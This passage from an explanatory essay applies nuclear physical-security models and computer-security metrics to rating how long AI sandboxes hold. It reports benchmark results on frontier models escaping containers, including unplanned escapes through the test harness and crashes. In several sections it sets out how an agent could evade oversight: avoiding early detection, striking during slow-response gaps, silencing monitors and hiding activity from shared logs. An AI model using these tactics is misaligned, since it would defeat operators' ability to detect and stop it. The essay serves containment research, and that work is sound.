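Suppose that an on-call engineer stops an agent within 15 minutes nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the engineer is asleep with the phone off, and the response takes seven and a half hours. In the three-step example, the fast response interrupts the attack 93% of the time. The slow response never does, because the whole attack takes only seven hours. The overall chance of interruption is 0.9 × 0.93, or about 0.84, so the agent gets away 16% of the time. A planner who used the average response time, just under an hour, would count all three sensors as early enough to stop the attack and expect the agent to get away only 7% of the time.

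Assuming that times are normally distributed, as Bennett and Sasser do, doesn't solve this problem. A normal distribution with the same average and spread as these responses would imply that the engineer stops the agent before the alarm about a third of the time, which is impossible. Bennett and Sasser justify the assumption by treating each time as the sum of many smaller, independent times. This is reasonable for guards who have to pick up equipment, start a vehicle and drive across a site, but it fails when a single event, such as a missed phone call, accounts for most of the delay.

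The Sandia course tells planners to use a response time that guards can reliably meet, which should normally be longer than the average. For an AI developer, this would mean planning for the response time at 4 a.m. on a public holiday. Slow responses can be predictable. When a hijacked Ethiopian airliner reached Geneva early one Monday morning in February 2014, the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m.

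An attacker who knows about such gaps can strike during one, as the Hatton Garden gang did by drilling over a holiday weekend. The slow response, which otherwise happens one time in ten, then happens every time, and the chance of interruption in the example falls from 0.84 to zero. Even an accurate distribution of response times across all hours therefore doesn't apply when the attacker can choose the time.

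### An attacker who never starts the clock

Sandia National Laboratories expects a skilled attacker to avoid detection until he reaches the critical detection point, even if that slows him down. After that point, an alarm comes too late to save the target, so he hurries.

An agent in the three-step example might spend a week on the first two steps, working so carefully that each of the first two sensors has only a 0.05 chance of noticing it. With a three-hour response, the chance of interrupting the agent drops from 0.65 to about 0.10. The file is in much more danger, but a rating based only on total time would improve greatly because the sandbox held for roughly 24 times as long.

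Slowing an agent down at an early stage, before anything has detected it, is still worthwhile if somebody keeps looking for it. EASI assumes that an attacker triggers sensors only by moving from one place to the next, but some checks depend on time instead. Suppose a daily audit of the sandbox has a 10% chance of finding the careful agent. Over seven days, the chance that at least one audit finds it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, and the overall chance of interruption recovers to about 0.57.

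Very fast attacks cause the opposite problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protecting equipment such as the Large Hadron Collider, divides the response time into stages: detecting the fault, deciding whether to act, transmitting a signal, operating a switch, and waiting for the machine to reach a safe state. Planners of AI containment could easily forget the last stage. For example, revoking an access key may not end a session that the agent has already opened.

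The paper also describes failures that happen too quickly for detection and response to finish. If an agent can do its damage in two seconds, a faster on-call engineer won't help. The operator needs a measure that works without an alarm, such as keeping valuable files off the machine.

### Arriving in time is not enough

Guards can reach a burglar in time and still fail to stop him. Sandia therefore uses a second measure, the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that responders gain control once they arrive. In one of Snell's examples, four guards are certain to intercept seven attackers but have only a 0.06 chance of defeating them. Similarly, an engineer monitoring a sandbox might see the alarm at once but have no authority to switch anything off.

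Planners used to multiply the two probabilities to find a system's overall effectiveness. The 2007 course still uses this way of scoring a path for teaching, but calls it "now-discredited" and says that analysts should simulate the attack in detail. One weakness of multiplying the probabilities is that they aren't independent. In another of Snell's examples, the guards' chance of winning is 0.9 after an early alarm and 0.7 after a late one. He suggests calculating effectiveness separately for each sensor and then combining the results.

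### Do the sensors fail independently?

Multiplying the sensors' chances of failure is correct only if one failure doesn't make another more likely. Under this assumption, very poor sensors can combine into a very good system. Snell notes that six sensors with a 0.35 chance of detection each have a combined chance of 0.92. But if all six read the same log, and an agent keeps its activity out of that log, they all miss it. If the sensors always fail together, the combined chance is 0.35, the same as for one sensor.

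If the first two sensors in the three-step example overlap so much that the first catches only agents the second would also catch, the chance of interruption is 0.5 rather than 0.65. With real monitors, the chance will probably fall between these two figures, and an operator can find out where only by testing the monitors together against the same attacks.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) treats detection as depending on the sensor's chance of picking something up, how often people assess the alarm correctly, how long they take and how many nuisance alarms there are. An operator who turns up a monitor's sensitivity may therefore detect less, if the added nuisance alarms lead staff to start dismissing alarms.

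### Does the planner know the path?

EASI analyses one path at a time, so its result depends on how well the planner guesses which path the attacker will take. A typical nuclear facility has hundreds of possible paths, according to the Sandia course. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) describes SAVI, a program that searched every path through a model of a site for the ten most vulnerable, and a successor to SAVI. Sandia National Laboratories now offers PathTrace, a tool that finds the quickest, the stealthiest and the most vulnerable paths.

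These programs are a good answer to the objection that a planner might pick the wrong path from a known set, but they can't find a path that nobody has put in the model. A planner can walk round a building and list its doors, ducts and walls, but may still miss a disused lift shaft. Nobody can list a sandbox's undiscovered software flaws this way.

The model also starts with the attacker outside. Sandia analyses insiders separately, because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass some of the protection. An AI agent is more like an insider, since it starts with credentials and permission to run programs. Some sensors that would detect an outsider are useless against the agent, because its presence is normal.

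### What if the attacker goes for the alarm?

EASI allows for alarms that fail to get through, but it treats such a failure as an accident with a fixed probability. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) acknowledged that earlier methods assessed physical and computer security separately. Those methods did not model an attacker who disables a sensor by hacking it and then breaks in.

*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) adds such an attack to the calculation. It models a hypothetical nuclear site and combines a physical attack with a cyber attack on one of the security system's digital components. The combined attack significantly reduced the system's effectiveness. In the three-step example, if an agent silences the first two sensors before they can report it, the chance of interruption falls from 0.65 to zero, even though the barriers would still hold for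 the full seven hours.

The assumption that the attacker can't tamper with the alarm is probably the most dangerous one to carry over to AI. A burglar needs special skills to do so, but an AI agent's monitors are software, which the agent is built to work on. An operator can reduce the risk by running the monitors on separate machines that the agent can't reach, but must then count the barrier around those machines as part of the sandbox.

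### Johnston's criticism and the replies

Roger Johnston, who worked on vulnerability assessment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, criticizes the whole approach. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2006), he says conventional security assessments are too often "full of sham rigor" and let the defenders define the problem.

In *Why Security Fails* (Belfer Center, 2015), Johnston mainly criticizes the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must withstand. Planners use this description both to design the protection and to test it, which Johnston calls circular. He cites an 82-year-old nun and her fellow protesters, who got deep into Y-12, an American nuclear facility. Everyone knew that protesters might trespass, but the people running the facility had not understood its weaknesses. A containment rating would face the same objection if a vendor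 built a sandbox to resist a named AI model and a laboratory then tested it with that model in the expected way.

Defenders of the method can reply that they no longer rely on path calculations alone. *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities*, published in 2019 by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, follows path analysis with scenario analysis, in which assessors work out particular attacks in detail. This lets them examine complex tactics, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training slides list as a weakness of path models. Sandia's scenarios include attackers who defeat sensors, interfere with communications or draw off some of the guards.

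The reply answers only part of Johnston's objection. To keep scenarios credible, Sandia tells analysts to check them against the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker, so that description still limits what they consider. Johnston wants frequent assessments by imaginative, independent people who won't suffer for reporting bad news.

The two sides agree more on how to use the results. Sandia lists as a limitation of its simplified model that it "does not readily show lack of vulnerability", so a low score is informative but a high one does not prove safety. Bennett and Sasser leave the user responsible for realistic inputs, and recommend changing them one at a time to see which matters most. Johnston also prefers to ask whether a change reduces the risk, rather than try to establish that a site is secure. An operator who distrusts the figure of 0.65 can still learn from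 the calculation that a faster response is worth paying for and a longer first step is not.

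## Has the resistance of computer systems ever been measured in time?

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have been trying to measure how long a computer system could resist an attacker. This is much harder than timing somebody cutting through a fence, which planners at a nuclear site can do. Some researchers have timed real attackers, and others have built scoring systems and formulas. Nobody has yet turned the results into a rating in hours that a buyer could rely on.

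### Work factor

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined the "work factor" as the cost of getting around a protection mechanism. A designer compares this cost with the attacker's resources. They credited the idea to physical security analysts and warned that it applied "only imperfectly" to computers.

Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try them all. A computer making a million guesses a second would finish in less than half a second.

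This calculation works because the attacker is only guessing. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that for many other mechanisms a systematic attack may be logically impossible. If a kernel correctly refuses to let one program read another's files, repeating the request won't help. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the software, and reliable estimates of how long that takes are "very difficult to make". Such mistakes were common, and in penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, users had always managed to write programs that got at information they weren't allowed to see.

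A burglar who knows of no bypass can still cut through a safe's steel. Where software has no equivalent of cutting, an attacker can get in only through a bypass, so the system's resistance is the time it takes to find and use one.

The 1975 paper also questioned relying on evidence of a break-in instead of preventing one. A thief who can't open a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet will damage the cabinet to get in, and the owner will see the damage. On a computer, a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records. The American government's separate times for covert and surreptitious entry depend on what an inspector could find afterwards, and a software break-in may leave no evidence.

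Smith (2012), who reviewed the 1975 principles, writes that both ideas later became widely accepted. By then people knew enough about other kinds of flaw to apply work factors to more than passwords. But Smith notes that the figures for different kinds of flaw often can't be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, yet the effort is quite different.

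### How Common Criteria evaluators score an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, tries to put different attacks on one scale. When evaluators find a possible way to break a product, they give the attack points for five factors, which Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain*, lists as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. More points mean a harder attack. Version 3.1 of the evaluators' manual sets them as follows:

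| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the target (window of opportunity) | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
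| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

The total gives the "attack potential" an attacker needs. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems*, which applies the scale to medical systems, lists the bands as basic (0 to 9 points), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more).

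Suppose an expert takes six weeks to find and exploit a flaw in a virtual machine, using public documents, a downloaded copy and an ordinary computer. The six weeks add 7 points, the expertise adds 6 and the other factors add none, for a total of 13. That score means the attack requires enhanced-basic potential, so the product can claim to resist only attackers with less than that.

Ruiz Gualda distinguishes two ways a manufacturer can respond if the flaw scores too low for the desired certificate. Modifying the product improves its security, while changing the operating environment that the certificate assumes does not. A sandbox vendor could make the second kind of change by labelling the sandbox "not for use with an internet connection".

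If the expert then publishes a program that carries out the attack, a layman can run it in an afternoon, and the score drops from 13 to 0 although the product has not changed. The general method gives one score for the time spent finding a flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. The version for smart cards scores identification and exploitation separately before adding them, which at least shows how much of the difficulty will disappear once somebody has found the flaw.

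Like the European grades for safes, the Common Criteria scale gives credit for scarce tools and knowledge, but its scores are much harder to convert back into time. An expert working for six weeks, a layman working for four months, and an expert who needs one afternoon and a piece of custom-made equipment all score 13. The scale also gives no points for anything under a day, so ten minutes and 23 hours count the same, although an operator needs to distinguish them to decide whether an on-call engineer can respond in time.

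An AI attacker would make this worse. If a hundred copies of an agent divided up the search and finished six weeks of work in a day, the attack's score for time would fall from 7 points to 0. Its score for expertise would not rise, because extra points are given there for different fields, not for more people.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide for European certification, also counts the attacker's access to sample devices. For most software this would add little to the score, because copies cost nothing.

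The scale accounts for detection only indirectly, through the difficulty of getting enough access. *Cost of Attack*, a slide from a security presentation, explicitly lists indifference to detection and the time before defenders take corrective action among an attacker's resources. It notes that having more of one resource reduces the need for the others. In its example, an outside auditor used work and special knowledge to get far into a client's network, then set off alarms and ran out of time.

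### Timing student attackers

The closest equivalent to testing a safe is to let people attack a computer system and record how long they take. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues described what they believed was the first such experiment. The researchers, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and City University in London, wanted a measure of security like the ones engineers use for reliability, such as the average time until a machine fails.

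They quickly saw that calendar time was the wrong measure, because a weak system can last for years if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including time, money, education, skill and experience. A system's security would then be its chance of surviving a given amount of effort. The experiment was meant partly to find out whether a single number could combine all of these.

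The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server, which its normal users kept using during the experiment. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. They reported their own activity, and an experimenter monitored them. The usual administrator continued his fairly modest checks.

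This was a better model for a sandbox test than it might seem, for two reasons. The attackers began inside the system with legitimate access, as an AI agent does. Unlike Marchand and colleagues in SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers planted no weaknesses, so any successful attack would reflect the system as its owner ran it.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. While attackers are learning, they rarely succeed. They then try standard attacks, and breaches become much more frequent. When those attacks run out, they have to invent new ones, and breaches become rare again. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which engineers often use to model random equipment failures.

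A later paper, described below, reports from these experiments that a team of two non-professionals needed about four hours for a breach on average. If that average applied to an exponential distribution, the chance that a system survived t hours of attack would be:

**P(survival) = e^(−t/4)**

The team would then have a 22% chance of getting in during the first hour, and a 14% chance of still being outside after eight. A rating based on a 95% chance of survival could be no longer than about 12 minutes, even though the average time to get in is four hours.

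An exponential distribution also means that failed attempts bring the attacker no closer. Somebody who has drilled halfway through a steel door needs only the other half of the time to finish, but a team that has failed for three hours against this system still needs four more on average. An operator therefore can't work out how much time is left from how long an attack has been going on.

But the distribution applies only to standard attacks, which a well-maintained sandbox should mostly stop. A capable attacker would spend most of its time in the innovative phase, where Jonsson and Olovsson expected few breaches and so had less to measure.

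### A formula that gives an answer in days

In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to calculate how long a system would resist an attack without staging one. They had to estimate how much a set of security improvements had helped an industrial control system.

Their model covers an attacker in one of three situations. If the attacker already has a working exploit (a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known flaw in the target, the attack takes one working day. If the target has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready, each flaw the attacker tries takes 5.8 days. If none of the known flaws is usable, the attacker has to find a new one or wait for somebody else to. The expected time is:

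**T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃**

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three situations. P₁ is the chance that the attacker has an exploit ready, and u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws. The model calculates P₁ as:

**P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)**

The component has v known flaws, the attacker has m exploits ready, and k is 9,447, the number of flaws in a public database at the time.

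For example, the most vulnerable component had 19 known flaws, and the model gives an expert 450 exploits. P₁ is then about 0.60. Experts can use any known flaw, so u is zero and t₂ is 5.8 days. The answer is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. The results for all four levels of skill, in days, were:

| Known flaws in the component | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
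| 19, before the improvements | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 11, after the improvements | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| None (hypothetical) | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The improvements removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system, but only eight of the 19 in the component that attackers were most likely to use. An expert attacker would need less than a day longer. Counting fixes can therefore overstate how much security has improved, and this probably holds even if the individual numbers are wrong.

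These estimates may well be wrong. McQueen and colleagues chose one day for a ready-made exploit "somewhat arbitrarily", based partly on the four hours from the Swedish experiments. They gave a novice 50 exploits because one website offered that many, and assumed that the number grows exponentially with skill. They based the share of flaws that each kind of attacker could use on an expert's judgement of 20 examples. They acknowledge that nobody had validated the estimates.

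When a system has no known flaws, as in the bottom row of the table, the formula depends only on the attacker's skill and on general averages, such as 30.42 days between new flaws. A carelessly written container and the best microVM would both get 21 days against an expert. The model therefore can't distinguish between well-maintained products, which are the ones sandbox buyers would most want to compare.

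Later researchers tried to improve on the Idaho formula. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* divides a system into zones and predicts an attacker's path using a model from biology of how predators hunt. It offers the result mainly for comparing designs. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* revises the Idaho formula because of mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

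### Intrusions and exploits outside the laboratory

In 2014, the Swedish researcher Hannes Holm tested the exponential assumption on a far larger scale, using intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution, in which very long intervals are more common, fitted the time between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. For the time until a computer's first intrusion, the best fit was a Pareto distribution, in which many computers have their first intrusion early and a few go an extremely long time without one.

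An average can be almost meaningless for data like this. For example, if the chance of a system lasting longer than t days were 1/t for t ≥ 1 (a simple Pareto distribution, not the one Holm fitted), half of the systems would fall within two days and one in a hundred would last more than 100 days, but the average would be infinite. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a very long average time to compromise for a product that usually fell within a few days.

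Holm also found that the time to the next compromise tended to get shorter with each intrusion, so past survival and past failure both help predict the next compromise, and an exponential model ignores them. But his data count calendar time, including days when nobody was attacking, and omit undetected intrusions. They show how long computers in use went without a detected intrusion, which depends on how often people attacked them as well as how well they resisted.

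In 2017, RAND published a study of more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. After finding a usable flaw, the exploit writers took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. The exploits and the flaws behind them remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter stayed unknown for less than about a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

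The 22 days don't include the time spent finding the flaw, so they are not a resistance time. The long life of the exploits is more worrying for anyone who publishes ratings, because a rating could be wrong for years before anybody noticed.

Attackers have since become faster at exploiting publicly known flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. This differs from RAND's measurement because a fix gives attackers a strong hint about where to look. Both measurements are also out of date, because they describe people working largely without the AI models of 2026.

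### What does a working attack cost?

Resistance can be measured in money without choosing the attackers or knowing how they work. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break". A software maker would offer a reward for the first new flaw reported, and raise the reward until somebody claimed it. If the reward reached $50,000 before anyone came forward, the maker would have some evidence that finding a flaw cost about that much.

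Companies now run bug bounties, which usually pay a fixed reward for each type of flaw. One directly relevant to sandboxes is kvmCTF, a contest Google opened in 2024. It offered $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine running on KVM, software that many microVMs also use. At an assumed $125 an hour, that would pay for 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

Such a virtual machine may resist for less than a year, since ten people might do the work in five weeks. An unclaimed reward shows only that nobody who knew about the offer, had the skill and was willing to sell thought it worth the trouble. Criminals or governments may pay more than the bounty, and an attacker who wants what is inside the machine has no reason to sell at all. The price also depends on demand, so an exploit for a popular phone would cost more than one for an obscure phone that was equally hard to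 break.

A price at least includes the search for the flaw, which RAND's figure of 22 days excludes. It is also the most direct form of work factor, since a defender can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. But the attacker pays most of the cost only once, and the price doesn't show how long a break-in takes.

### Can one flaw make every measurement worthless?

Software has no physical thickness to slow an attacker, so one newly found flaw can cut a sandbox's resistance from months to seconds, much as happened with the SecuRam locks. Some people argue that this makes measuring resistance pointless.

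Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, calls this objection the "binary nature of security" and traces it to two articles by Bruce Schneier about whether computer security could have its own version of UL. On this view, a system either has a flaw or it doesn't. A reviewer who misses a subtle flaw will give the system a high score, which should fall to zero when the next reviewer finds the flaw.

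Yee replies that security is binary only against an attacker with unlimited resources. Such an attacker could also break almost every cipher, yet cryptographers still choose key lengths by how much work they would take to break. Real attackers have limited time and money, so it makes sense to measure how much they need.

A cryptographer can estimate how much computation the best known attack on a cipher needs and increase it by lengthening the key, but a sandbox has no equivalent setting. The nearest thing is randomisation, which most operating systems use to hide parts of a program in unpredictable places, much as some makers of high-end safes vary the position of their relockers. If there were 65,536 equally likely positions and an attacker could try one a second, a correct guess would take about nine hours on average. In practice, many versions have turned out much weaker than such calculations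 imply, because attackers found other ways to learn the positions.

Yee divides the work of a testing team into D, the hours spent discovering a flaw, E, the hours spent engineering an attack, and X, the hours spent running it. Suppose D is 400 hours, E is 80 hours and X is six minutes. A team that starts from nothing needs just over 480 hours. A team that knows where the flaw is needs just over 80, and anyone who has the finished attack program needs six minutes. All three figures are correct measurements of the same sandbox, so whoever publishes a rating has to state which one it gives.

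The total also depends on the team's skill and luck, and measuring it changes how long the next team would need. Yee compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the host opens one of three doors and so changes the contestant's best choice. Even if the testers publish only the total and keep their methods secret, a second team learns that a flaw can be found in about 480 hours of work, and needn't spend time on anything harder. This probably helps attackers only a little if the product is popular, since they already assume that it has flaws, but it helps them more if the product looked too strong to be worth attacking.

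Keeping the flaw secret keeps the measurement valid but leaves the product vulnerable. If the flaw is fixed, the product is safer, but the measurement applies to a version nobody should be using. Counting the remaining flaws instead is also difficult, because anyone who could identify them all would fix them.

Vilhelm Verendel, also of Chalmers, made a broader criticism in 2009 after surveying research on quantified security from 1981 to 2008. He found the validity of most methods strikingly unclear, because researchers had seldom tested them against data from real systems or compared them with one another. Many researchers had also borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability engineering without showing that they held for security. Both criticisms apply to the Idaho formula and, given what Holm found, to the exponential times from the student experiments, at least when those times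 are used as a guide to other systems.

This is strong evidence against the methods people had tried, but not proof that measurement is impossible. Some of the faults are fairly easy to fix. For example, Yee objects to ranking systems on a single scale and recommends separate measures for different needs. A medical database must above all be available in an emergency, while a database of spies should destroy its contents rather than reveal them. A sandbox label could likewise give separate times for copying data out and for damaging the host.

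Repeated testing could help with the fixed flaws. Yee suggests that it would probably take several rounds of attack and repair to predict the cost of finding the next flaw from the cost of the last. If comparable teams needed 40 hours to break a sandbox, then 90 after the first fix and 200 after the second, its maker would have some reason to expect the next flaw to be harder still to find. If they needed 40, 45 and 38 hours, the fixes would be making little difference. With human experts, each round takes weeks of scarce labour, and each team brings different skills. An AI model can start every round from the same saved state, with no memory of the flaws it found before, which makes repeated testing far more practical than it was in 2001.

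## How long do sandboxes and safeguards hold in tests with AI?

SandboxEscapeBench, the container-escape benchmark from Marchand and colleagues, already uses this kind of repetition, giving each AI model five fresh tries at each of 18 tasks. The times given for those tasks are only estimates, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how many hours human experts need to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

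### How often the agents got out

One expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5, and two others then graded them independently. Each pair of experts gave the same grade to between nine and eleven of the 18 tasks, and never differed by more than two grades. The table below uses the first expert's grades. It covers three of the nine models in the original test: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model had 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

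| Grade | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The grades also reflect the kind of work involved, so some grade 3 tasks have longer estimated times than either grade 4 task. The easiest weaknesses are careless settings like those common in developers' tools and improvised test environments. The two larger models escaped from containers with these weaknesses every time.

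The 41% average at grade 3 is misleading because Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 tries at three of the tasks and in none of 19 tries at the other four. A container with one of the first three weaknesses would almost certainly have failed, while one with any of the other four might have held against this model at this budget. The evidence for those four is weak, because five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%, according to the paper's confidence intervals.

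The paper gives three different overall success rates for Opus 4.5: 49%, 52% and 56%. Its detailed results can account for all three. They show 44 successful tries, which is 49% of the 90 planned. Six tries seem to have produced no score, probably because of errors, and 44 is 52% of the remaining 84. The 56% matches the share of tasks that the model solved at least once (10 out of 18), although the paper reports it as a share of tries. The best estimate of the chance that a single try succeeds is therefore 52%.

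The paper also reports that no model succeeded at grade 4 or 5, yet its results table credits Opus 4.5 with two successes at one grade 5 task. Opus 4.5 had found an easier way through that task than the researchers planned, which probably explains the discrepancy. This was one of four unplanned escape routes that models found during development. Two of the four went through the test equipment around the container rather than the container itself. The researchers closed these routes as they found them, but unlike most operators, they are security specialists who were checking the records of successful escapes for such gaps.

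### What a bigger budget or a hint buys

Many of the tries cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to repeat them, but repetition helps only when success depends partly on luck. On one task, successful tries used very different numbers of tokens, so many short tries might work as well as a long one. On another, successful tries all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent has to do a minimum amount of work and that an attacker would do better to spend the money on longer tries.

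The average success rate across all the tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. In an invented example, if raising the budget from 100,000 tokens to a million added 15 percentage points, raising it to ten million would add about another 15. Success against a single weakness may not rise as smoothly. Marchand and colleagues warn that a container that holds against an agent with 100,000 tokens may still fail against the same agent with more.

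The number of tokens an attack takes also depends on the software and instructions around the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment, on hacking tasks other than container escapes, in which researchers improved both. The improved agent matched the ordinary one's 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens. If the same ratio held for container escapes, which is only a guess, a well-designed agent could do with 2.5 million tokens what a plain one does with about 19 million. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench were fairly plain, with no web search and no lasting memory.

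To separate finding a weakness from using it, Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that revealed the specific weakness or its type. At budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models much faster. At larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks and let it finish with far fewer tokens, but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learned more about the container by exploring it unaided, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too soon. A container's resistance to a model like Opus 4.5 could therefore drop sharply when somebody announces a weakness, even if nobody publishes a working attack.

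A sandbox can also look strong because the attacker gives up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of the failures that the researchers examined, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out, and it often refused to continue without proof of authorisation. Claude Opus 4.5 kept going until it ran out of tokens. A vendor that tested a sandbox with GPT-5.2 would measure the model's tendency to stop as well as the sandbox's strength, and a real attacker might find a way to remove that tendency.

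### The results from newer models

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, posted on 23 March 2026, reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The researchers tested it and other new models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

| Grade | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
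|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 3 | 86% | 69% | 71% | 66% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 87% | 33% | 47% | 47% |
| All tries | 84% | 66% | 68% | 64% |

The newer models had forty times as many tokens as the earlier ones, so the results aren't directly comparable, and some of the improvement probably comes from the larger budget. But the budget doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead over the other three, which had the same 100 million tokens and failed every grade 4 attempt.

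Saying that Mythos Preview solved every task at least once slightly overstates its performance, since it solved one of the grade 4 tasks only once in five tries. If its true success rates matched the observed ones and the tries were independent, a second run of the whole test would have only about a 60% chance of solving every task again. This gives an operator little reassurance, because an attacker can make more than five tries.

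Mythos Preview did much better on grade 5 tasks than on grade 4 tasks, although the experts thought grade 5 tasks would take a professional longer. The other three models also did better at grade 5. This could be a quirk of the grade 4 tasks, since there were only two, but it counts against any simple conversion of human hours into AI effort.

The benchmark's records include the clock time of each try, which can overstate how long a container resisted. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged about 509 minutes per try, mainly because errors in OpenAI's service delayed it. Counting all of that time as resistance would include hours when the attacker wasn't working. Testers of physical safes count only net working time to avoid this problem.

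### Why a crash counts as a failure

With the longer budgets, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to escape. Marchand and colleagues counted these attempts as failures because the agent had not read the file on the host. They add that in a real system, a crash would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 tries, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14, so no working sandbox kept it in. The other three models had crashed the sandbox in 47% to 65% of their failures. Crashes typically came about 11% of the way through the record of a try, and the agent could do nothing useful with its remaining tokens. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at the largest budgets, but the researchers attribute this largely to crashes, so the models might have done better if somebody had restarted the sandbox.

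A crash can warn the operator of an escape attempt, but only if the operator responds to it. Software that automatically restarts a crashed container gives the agent another try and may record the crash only as a line in a log. Half of Mythos Preview's 14 crashes came on the two grade 4 tasks, where it escaped in 20% and 40% of tries. With five tries at either task, it would probably escape. If the operator shut everything down after the first crash and the agent could make only one try at a time, its chance of escape would stay at 20% or 40%, because every failure was a crash.

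The same policy, which acts only after a fatal crash, would help far less against easier weaknesses. Mythos Preview escaped in 84% of its tries across all 18 tasks, and the policy would not have stopped those escapes. An attacker that starts a hundred copies at once would lose little if a few crashed, unless the operator could stop the rest within minutes.

### What the benchmark leaves out

SandboxEscapeBench tested agents without a monitor watching them, so it can't show how much worse they would do if they had to avoid detection. AISI has since added real-time monitoring to its own tests after an incident with its agents, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

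The planted weaknesses are a bigger obstacle to using the results as a rating. For known weaknesses like these, the chance of an escape from a real container is roughly:

**P(escape) = P(weakness is present) × P(agent exploits it)**

SandboxEscapeBench estimates only the second factor, the chance that a model escapes when the weakness is present. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator's container has a 5% chance of having a grade 3 weakness. With Mythos Preview's 86% success rate, the chance of an escape by that route would be about 4%. An operator who installs updates promptly and keeps the settings tight can greatly reduce the first factor, but the test doesn't measure that reduction because the weakness is always present. The formula also leaves out flaws nobody has found yet. A buyer can't use these results to estimate whether a well-kept container would hold for an hour or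 a year.

The benchmark also doesn't cover escapes from virtual machines, attacks on hardware or attempts to persuade staff. AISI keeps a private set of tasks, which should help if future models learn the public solutions from the internet.

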